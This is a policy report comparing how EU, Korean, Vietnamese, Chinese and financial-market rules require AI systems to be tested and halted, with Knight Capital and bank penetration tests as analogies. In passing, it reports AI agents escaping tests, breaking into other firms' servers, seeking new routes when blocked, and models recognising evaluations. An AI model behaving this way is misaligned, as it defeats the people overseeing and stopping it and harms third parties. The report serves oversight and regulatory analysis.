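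The Code also requires tests by independent outsiders, with two main exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff are enough. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described outside testing as an obligation of the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

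The Code links test results to decisions more closely than most voluntary schemes do. A signatory must define in advance how much risk is acceptable and may proceed only if the model stays within that limit. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. However, each company sets its own limit and has a commercial reason to choose one that its next model will meet.

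*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The consequences of refusing are modest. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

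Several signatories publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. The Code requires all signatories to send full versions to the AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where these would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company told the AI Office about a fault that its public report leaves out.

### The stop button in Article 14

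Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, must build this in before selling the system or tell customers what they need to install.

The customer's staff press the stop button. Article 26 requires the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the station near Boston, anyone could have stopped the escalator, but nobody did. Giving the job to particular people makes such inaction less likely, provided one of them is on duty when something goes wrong.

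The Act doesn't define "safe state". Engineers use the phrase for a condition in which a machine can't hurt anyone, such as when a saw's blade has stopped. Many AI systems have no obvious safe state. Suppose a water company uses an agent to monitor pressure and close valves before a pipe bursts. If the agent halts with the valves closed, a hospital may lose its water, but if they are open, a burst pipe may flood a street.

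The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk systems, including one on human oversight. A general standard probably can't define a safe state for every use, but it could require each provider to specify its system's safe state and prove that the system reaches it when stopped, even halfway through a task.

### Who can order a halt

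National authorities and the Commission have to order a company to act, because they cannot press the stop button themselves. National authorities give these orders for most AI systems, and the Commission gives them for general-purpose models.

Article 79 requires a national authority to investigate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it can include disabling systems that customers already have. This makes a recall the closest thing in the Act to a government kill switch, although the company has to carry it out.

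If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system in its own country and notify the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, they must restrict the system too. Under Article 81, the Commission settles any dispute within six months of the notice.

Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing safety mark. Article 82 is the most useful of the three in an emergency because it lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

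*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with certain duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding.

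A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. That is more than the highest daily fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would total in a year.

Article 93 has no deadlines and no emergency procedure. Its wording doesn't make a withdrawal depend on a prior evaluation, so the Commission could in theory request one on the day it learned of a danger, though it might not be able to defend that decision in court. A European withdrawal would leave the model running elsewhere, and an agent on an American server can attack a European company as easily as one in Paris can.

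### A faulty agent at a water company

Suppose the water company is French, and a Dutch software company built its agent on an American developer's model. The agent closes the valves that supply a hospital, and a patient becomes seriously ill as a result. If the high-risk rules already applied, the companies and authorities would have the following duties and powers.

| Who | What they must or may do | Time limit |
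|---|---|---|
| Water company | Monitor the agent, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and tell the software company and the French authority | "Without undue delay", or immediately after a serious incident |
| Software company | Fix, disable, withdraw or recall the agent | Immediately |
| Software company | Report the incident to the French authority | 15 days, 10 if someone dies, or 2 if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
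| French authority | Take appropriate measures after receiving the report | 7 days |
| Model developer | Report the incident to the AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 15 days under the Code for serious harm to health |
| Commission | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |

The Act requires the fastest action from the water company, which is closest to the valves. This is sensible, because the company can disconnect the agent without understanding what went wrong. But the Act sets no deadline in hours for suspending the agent, and a manager who isn't sure the agent caused the problem could reasonably take a day to check.

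A fault in the underlying model is harder to deal with, because agents at other companies could have the same fault. The American developer is best placed to notice this, but may not hear of the incident until well after the water company does. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, so the French authority can't give the developer orders and would have to ask the Commission to act. Meanwhile, other water companies would continue to use agents with the same fault.

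The procedure is simpler if one company made both the model and the agent. The AI Office then supervises both, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

### Models still in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. European officials and lawmakers disagree about whether this exemption covers accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

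Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a developer's loss of control affected the EU's internal market. According to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say the current rules do not cover that phase. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), points out that the Act is product legislation and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market".

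The Commission argues that the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and developers must notify the Commission while a model is still in development. This position is strongest for models that a company intends to sell and much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company will ever use, such as the OpenAI research model that did most of the damage. But the other model in that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on sale for two days when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI would struggle to claim the exemption for the whole incident.

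Herbosch (2026) similarly argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

Even if the Commission is right, withdrawal would not help in such cases, because an unreleased model is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. In July this would have been far more useful than a recall, provided OpenAI could enforce it on its own agents.

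### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq.

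OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their summer break-ins before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They also volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly judged insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

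Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, as OpenAI was in July. Companies can't report what they don't know about, so a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

Companies may also disagree with the Commission about what they have to report. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report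 on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended and causes no measurable harm. Such incidents can warn regulators of a problem before it does harm.

The AI Office has about 125 staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

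Export controls, as well as staff numbers, can limit testing. After the American export controls in June, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But if the US government forbids the company to give foreigners access, the company has to break one law or the other. A government that hosts the developers can therefore obstruct another government's red-teaming without intending to.

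In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the Act's other measures, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Virkkunen has said only that investigations are possible.

### The postponed stop button

The duties for high-risk systems were also due to take effect in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before that deadline. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up national authorities.

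In December 2026, no company has to provide the stop button that Article 14 describes, and the French water company has no duty under the Act to suspend its agent. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will stay exempt until someone changes their design significantly. A provider could avoid the rules for years by selling its system before December 2027 and leaving its design unchanged.

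Giving companies time is fair when the standards they need don't exist yet, but a water company doesn't need a technical standard to put someone in charge of an agent or to suspend it when it appears dangerous. The EU could have kept the August date for those duties and postponed only the ones that depend on engineering details.

### Self-assessment and ways around the rules

The November letter mainly criticizes the Act for making its most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report supports this demand, because METR needed access to the company's internal data to make it.

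Providers also make some of the most important judgements themselves. A company whose product is for a sensitive area, such as hiring, can decide that the product performs only a narrow or preparatory task and so isn't high-risk. The product then doesn't need a stop button. Authorities can overrule the decision and fine a company that misclassified its product to avoid the rules, but only if they discover the misclassification.

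A developer can also avoid the rules by selling a general-purpose agent on terms that forbid high-risk uses. If a water company connects the agent to its valves anyway, the Act treats the water company as the provider. The company must then meet all of a provider's duties, including building the stop button, for a product whose inner workings it may not understand.

The Act's testing duties can become stricter without a new law, which is the best argument in its defence. A fixed list of tests from 2024 would have been out of date before enforcement began. Because Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art, a developer can't rely indefinitely on tests that were good enough for an earlier model. The Commission can also change the computing threshold, and the drafters can revise the Code as evaluators learn more.

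This flexibility is valuable only if testing methods keep up with the models. Evaluation awareness may make even the best available test unreliable, so a developer could meet its testing duty and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office also needs people who can tell good testing from bad, or the leading companies' existing practices will define "state of the art".

Article 14 will be slower to adapt. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. If the standard defines a safe stop in a way that suits a program that only scores job applications, the makers of agents could still rely on that standard until the standards bodies agree on a new one.

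## Rules in Korea, Vietnam and China

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop an AI system or service. Five of those are Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese. Korean officials have been able to request an emergency shutdown under a 2020 law, whereas no European official can press the stop button that the AI Act describes.

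### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central administrative agency to request an emergency shutdown from a developer, provider or user if it is needed "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". An emergency shutdown means halting the technology and cutting off the services it provides to others. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

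Officials can therefore act before an incident occurs, whereas American officials would have to wait for one under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the danger must be physical, so an agent that was emptying bank accounts would not qualify.

Article 60 also doesn't require companies to build a means of shutdown. The Minister of Science and ICT may include emergency shutdown in a published list of minimum protection measures, and may recommend that companies adopt them. Companies have no firm duty until they receive a request, and by then it may be too late to work out how to halt the system. The American bill would require companies to have a means of shutdown before any request is made.

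The power is dispersed among many officials. The Act does not define "central administrative agency", though another article extends the term to agencies under the president and the prime minister. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated institution, could deal with an emergency.

If an agent running a Korean city's water valves cut off a hospital, the ministries responsible for water, health and technology could each request a shutdown, but Article 60 does not make any of them responsible for doing so. One advantage of this arrangement is that a health ministry may recognise a dangerous medical system sooner than a technology regulator would, and it does not need anyone's permission to act. To benefit from this, each ministry would need staff who watch for such dangers and know which company to call.

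Perez reports no case in which an agency has used the power. The mechanism seems unfinished, since Korea's newer AI law mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

### What the AI Framework Act adds

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI regime, meaning a single law that covers many sectors.

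Companies whose systems took more than a set amount of computing power to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and monitor and respond to safety accidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI must have plans for managing risk and protecting users, and assign people to oversee the system. The Act does not name red-teaming as a way to assess risks, so a company could rely on less demanding tests.

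Perez points out that responding to an accident and overseeing a system both depend on being able to stop it, which the Act does not require. The Minister of Science and ICT can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine a company that disobeys. A company that offered high-impact AI without any human oversight might have to withdraw it until it had appointed someone to oversee it. But the minister must investigate first, and can only issue the order if the company has breached the Act. If a company has met all its duties and its system is still dangerous, the minister cannot use this power. The EU's Article 82 was written for that situation, but Korea would have to rely on Article 60.

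### How Vietnam divides the duty to stop

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) quotes one of the officials behind the law as saying that it "ensures a higher safety level than South Korea's basic framework". The law's text supports this claim on emergency stops. Perez considers the law's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey.

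Article 12 assigns duties after a "serious incident". The developer and the provider that offers the system under its own name must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies verify the report and guide the response. When necessary, they can also require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment, even if the company has not failed to meet its duties.

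The trigger, a serious incident, is defined broadly. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation published by the government's news portal, VGP, defines it as an event during a system's operation that causes significant harm or "poses a risk" of it. This includes harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. Disruption of information systems critical to national security also counts.

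Because a risk is enough, Vietnamese officials could probably act on a credible report of a dangerous jailbreak before any criminal had used it, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not clearly allow. However, "public order" could also cover a chatbot that embarrasses the government. Lawyers quoted by Le say that the law's broadly worded prohibitions give local authorities extensive enforcement powers, and so does this definition. Article 12 sets no time limit on a suspension and no conditions for lifting it, so a company in Anthropic's position in June would again have to negotiate to resume service.

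Another weakness is that the explicit duty to suspend a system falls on the companies that make and supply it. A Vietnamese water company could switch off a faulty agent faster than anyone else, but it would have no specific duty to do so, just a general duty to detect and correct dangerous incidents promptly. Once the EU's rules apply, they will require a company in this position to suspend the agent.

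Officials can also suspend a system if an inspection shows that its provider misdescribed the risk. They can suspend or terminate a system that was already running when the law took effect if they decide that it poses a risk of serious harm. Otherwise, such systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

### Vietnam's checks before use

High-risk systems in Vietnam must pass a conformity assessment before they go into service. The assessor checks whether the provider manages risks and data, keeps technical records and logs, and has designed the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. The law also forbids anyone to obstruct or disable these controls. It doesn't require anyone to test the system by attacking it, so an assessor could approve a control that a capable agent would get around.

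On 30 June Vietnam's prime minister decided which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes entries in six sectors, including surgical robots, software that approves loans and 31 categories in transport. Providers of some listed systems must use an outside assessor, while others may assess their own. The list does not cover water supply, so the water company's agent would need no assessment, though Article 12 would still apply after an accident.

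A company can also keep a system off the list by having a person review its decisions. Dang and Le explain in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* that the exemption generally requires independent, substantive review before a decision takes effect. This is a sensible incentive if the reviewer has time to question the system's decisions. A clerk who approves 500 loan decisions an hour offers little protection, and inspectors would have to distinguish that kind of approval from substantive review.

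The law gives companies that use high-risk systems a financial reason to stop them early. These companies must usually compensate victims even if they followed every rule, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer.

Much of Vietnam's system is new or unfinished. A government decree in May set a 72-hour deadline for preliminary reports of serious incidents, looser than in earlier drafts, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Companies are supposed to report through a national online portal, but VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) found that month that the portal was not yet operating and that it was unclear which organisations could carry out assessments. The main deadline for high-risk systems is 1 March 2027, but those in use in healthcare, education and finance before mid-August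 2026 have until September 2027.

### China's question banks

China goes further than Korea or Vietnam in making testing a condition of offering a chatbot to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment must cover. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

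TC260-003 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

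A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A third holds at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. Western regulators could usefully adopt a similar limit on refusing harmless questions, and could have used it to check how many harmless requests Fable 5's new classifier blocked.

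The company submits its assessment and other material, such as its test questions and blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The provincial office reviews the filing and passes it to the national office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

These tests are closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming because the company fixes the questions in advance. A 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude remarks, but one reliable answer about a pathogen could matter more than the other 999. The tests give regulators a score they can compare across models on the content they care about, but little evidence of how a model would fare against a determined attacker or behave as an agent.

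### Stopping an answer, a user or a service

The 2023 Measures also mainly regulate content. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider can warn them or suspend their account. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the whole service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

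TC260-003 adds a rule for suspending users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Perez finds nothing in it that requires a company to be able to halt a model or service. A company could therefore pass the assessment without a tested way to shut down an agent.

### What changed in China in 2026

In 2026 China issued rules that deal more directly with dangerous systems. The first, on "human-like interactive" services such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat in such a service to limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and to keep the records. The article does not restrict the threat to unlawful content, so it could plausibly apply to a companion that kept manipulating its users after its operators tried to correct it.

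Regulators can suspend new registrations and, if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, order it to stop the service. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), even when people have been hurt, so a large company has much more to fear from the stop order. App stores must also reject or remove apps that break the rules. The measures require providers to plan in advance for ending a service safely and to warn users before closing it, which most laws on stopping AI don't address.

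The second document, TC260-005, is a set of ethics and safety guidelines published in May. The guidelines call for people to "maintain human control" and for service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms", according to a translation of the official explanation that Perez quotes. They come closest to treating loss of control as a danger in itself, but they are not binding. The binding duty to stop a threatening service covers AI companions and similar products, though an agent that writes code or makes payments may do more damage if it escapes control.

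This gap is becoming more important as Chinese models improve. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Tarun Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. None of the Chinese rules in Perez's survey is addressed to the websites that distribute models, and suspending a service in China would not stop copies of an open-weight model from running abroad.

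### The same accident in three countries

The three countries ask for different evidence before a stop, and give the power to different people.

| | Korea | Vietnam | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must check | Risks throughout a system's life, with no set test | Risk management, records and human control in listed high-risk systems | Answers to a bank of questions, mainly about unlawful or harmful content |
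| When a company must act without an order | When it needs to respond to a safety accident, though the law doesn't mention stopping | After a serious incident, by fixing, suspending or recalling the system | When it finds illegal content or, in a human-like service, a major security threat |
| Who can demand a stop | Any central agency in an emergency, or the science minister after a breach | State agencies responsible for AI | The internet regulator and other departments |
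| What officials must show | Imminent harm to life or body, or a breach found by investigation | A serious incident, which can be a risk of significant harm | A violation that the provider won't correct, or serious circumstances |

Suppose a company in each country had been testing an unreleased model in July 2026 when its agents broke into another firm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Korea's Article 60 covers developers, so it wouldn't matter that the model was unreleased. But stolen code and passwords don't threaten anyone's life, so officials would probably have no grounds for a request unless the victim was something like a hospital.

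In China, neither set of measures would apply, because both regulate services and the company was not yet offering one. Officials would probably have to rely on general cybersecurity law.

Vietnam's law is the most likely of the three to cover the accident, because it applies to research and development as well as to products and counts harm to cybersecurity as a serious incident. The company would have to fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials could demand a suspension if it delayed. Officials can also require technical files and system logs during an inspection, which would help them check whether the agents had stopped. All of this depends on someone having traced the break-in to the company. In the real case, nobody had yet traced the break-in to OpenAI when Hugging Face removed the agents.

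## Financial regulation, where both tools are required

Tracing is easier in financial markets. A European trading firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind every order it sends to an exchange, because it must be able to cancel those orders at once. Large banks in Britain and the EU also have to let hired hackers attack their working systems. Regulators mostly apply the kill switch to trading software and the hacking tests to banks' computer networks, but they have years of experience with both.

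### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its order-routing software began buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the SEC, the US markets regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

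In the days before 1 August, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was designed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function. On 1 August new orders activated it, and it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

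In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't block any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

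Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when technical staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have lost Knight some business that morning but probably saved it hundreds of millions of dollars.

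### The American market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 to prevent such accidents, was already in force. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, before they reach an exchange. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

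In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it should have said the controls did comply. The review behind the certificate had mainly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Five months before the certificate, one trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight changed only the system involved.

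Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the accident cost. An AI developer may have less to lose from its own mistakes, since the damage from a runaway agent can fall mostly on others. Companies can also easily comply on paper with a duty to have controls and certify them, which is a reason to add shutdown drills to a law like the AI Kill Switch Act.

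### Europe's "kill functionality"

EU law is more specific. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. Kill functionality doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still own the shares it had bought by mistake.

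A trading firm asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, whether it needed a single button for everything. ESMA replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm could use several switches and procedures, provided that a single decision led to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. The firm's compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so people outside the trading desk can have orders withdrawn.

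Cancelling orders doesn't stop an algorithm from sending more, so firms must also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. They must test these shutdown arrangements every year. A separate annual test checks whether their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring screen failed under this kind of load.

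Much of the protection is automatic. Software must block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price, and alerts must reach staff within five seconds. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. At Knight's average rate, a limit of 10,000 trades would have ended the accident in about seven seconds.

Exchanges have their own kill switch, which a fault in a member firm's software can't disable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member's own systems can't cancel them and it asks the exchange to, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

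These rules have not ended accidents. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, regulators examined firms' controls on outgoing orders. Most firms had built them into their trading, but practices were "not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The non-binding briefing recommends that firms consider retesting when they change their kill switch or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

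According to the copy published by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, traders should also not be able to override the strictest limits, even by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, according to the same copy. The Act's stop-button duty therefore won't cover a trading agent, but the older financial rules already do.

### Hacking banks with the regulator's approval

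A penetration test is an attempt, with the owner's permission, to break into computer systems. In a threat-led test, the attackers copy the methods of criminals or foreign states that might target the bank being tested. Britain's programme for these tests, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in May 2018 with TIBER-EU, which MFSA's *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025) describes as the first such framework for the whole EU.

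TIBER-EU was not legally binding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for selected firms from January 2025. These firms must undergo one at least every three years, although the authorities can change the interval, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which financial firms are tested and how. It covers the banks whose failure would do the most damage, the largest payment companies and insurers, major exchanges, and the institutions that settle trades. Authorities can exempt a firm that poses little risk or add one that poses more.

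A small team inside the bank runs the test without telling the staff who defend its systems. An outside intelligence firm proposes attacks, the team chooses at least three, and the testers have at least 12 weeks to carry them out on live systems. If the testers get stuck, the team can help, for example by giving them access to an internal network. This shows what an intruder could do after getting in, even if the testers don't break through the outer defences in time.

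The lead tester needs at least five years' experience, and the authority can reject the bank's choice of testers. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in outside testers for every third test, according to *DORA*, a guide from the FMA, Austria's financial regulator.

Attacking a live bank is risky, so the head of the bank's team can suspend the test if it threatens real damage. The regulation also lists "scope and date kill switches" among the testers' duties, which presumably means their hacking tools must stop working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. Both safeguards could have helped in OpenAI's hacking test in July.

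The secrecy addresses a problem much like evaluation awareness. Defenders who knew about a test would be "more observant and alert" than usual, in the regulation's words, so the result would be a poor measure of their everyday performance. AI regulators could similarly have testers attack a model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer's monitoring staff. The model might still recognise the test, but it would have fewer clues than in a sandbox.

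### From finding to repair

The testers report within four weeks after the attack ends. Within ten weeks the defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack step by step. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For every fault, the plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

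A representative of the authority follows the test from beginning to end. The ECB can refuse to certify a badly run test or require the bank to repeat it. The certificate confirms only that the test met the rules, so a bank whose defences failed badly can still receive one. That gives banks less reason to arrange an easy test. The regulation sets a deadline for the repair plan but not for the repairs, so the bank's supervisors have to make sure the bank carries out the plan.

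When a bank operates in several EU countries, one authority leads the test and the others can take part or observe. The authorities can accept each other's results because they follow the same method. AI testers don't yet have a shared method, which is one reason their success rates are hard to compare.

### What regulators have published

Britain publishes the most informative results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times, an average of 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had left software unpatched, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities.

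Earlier tests had found similar problems. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security. This could mean that banks don't learn from the tests, or that each round covers different firms and harder attacks. The published reports don't show which explanation is right, because they don't name firms or state how many earlier faults remain. The Bank does warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

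Some evidence suggests that supervisors' attention changes what banks do. After a separate ECB exercise, a cyber stress test, the number of critical systems running on outdated technology fell by 41.2%, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), though banks would probably have replaced some of these systems anyway. Banks tend to spend too little on security because part of the benefit goes to other banks, and the ECB's scrutiny gave them more reason to spend.

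American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the UK's live attack tests with the American focus on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may disconnect a system, but it won't find a password stored in a spreadsheet.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Four features of finance make these tools work as well as they do. They carry over unevenly.

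| Feature of finance | Hosted frontier model | Agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can recognise the harmful action | Rarely | For some actions, such as payments | Rarely, and users can remove the check |
| There is a central point of cut-off | Yes, the developer's servers | Only if its actions pass through one | No |
| A licensed firm is responsible | No, though the main developers are known | Only if its user needs a licence | Only if its user needs a licence |
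| A supervisor sees the test results | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if the supervisor tests it |

An order for far too many shares is a mistake whatever the reason for it, so a program can block it without understanding it. This is harder with a chatbot's answer about a virus, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on its details and on who is asking. Simple limits are more promising for agents because they act through tools. For example, the wholesaler's bank could refuse any payment by its agent above €5,000, or any after the fiftieth in a day. But a numerical limit like this can't distinguish a command that repairs a server from one that breaks into it.

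The bank in this example acts like an exchange, because every payment must pass through it and the agent can't change its limits. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face over the internet, where no one has that kind of control. They also looked for a new route when the company closed the first one, whereas Knight's router did not resist being switched off. Experience from trading is therefore good evidence about how to organise a shutdown, but weak evidence about how to stop a system that tries to get around one.

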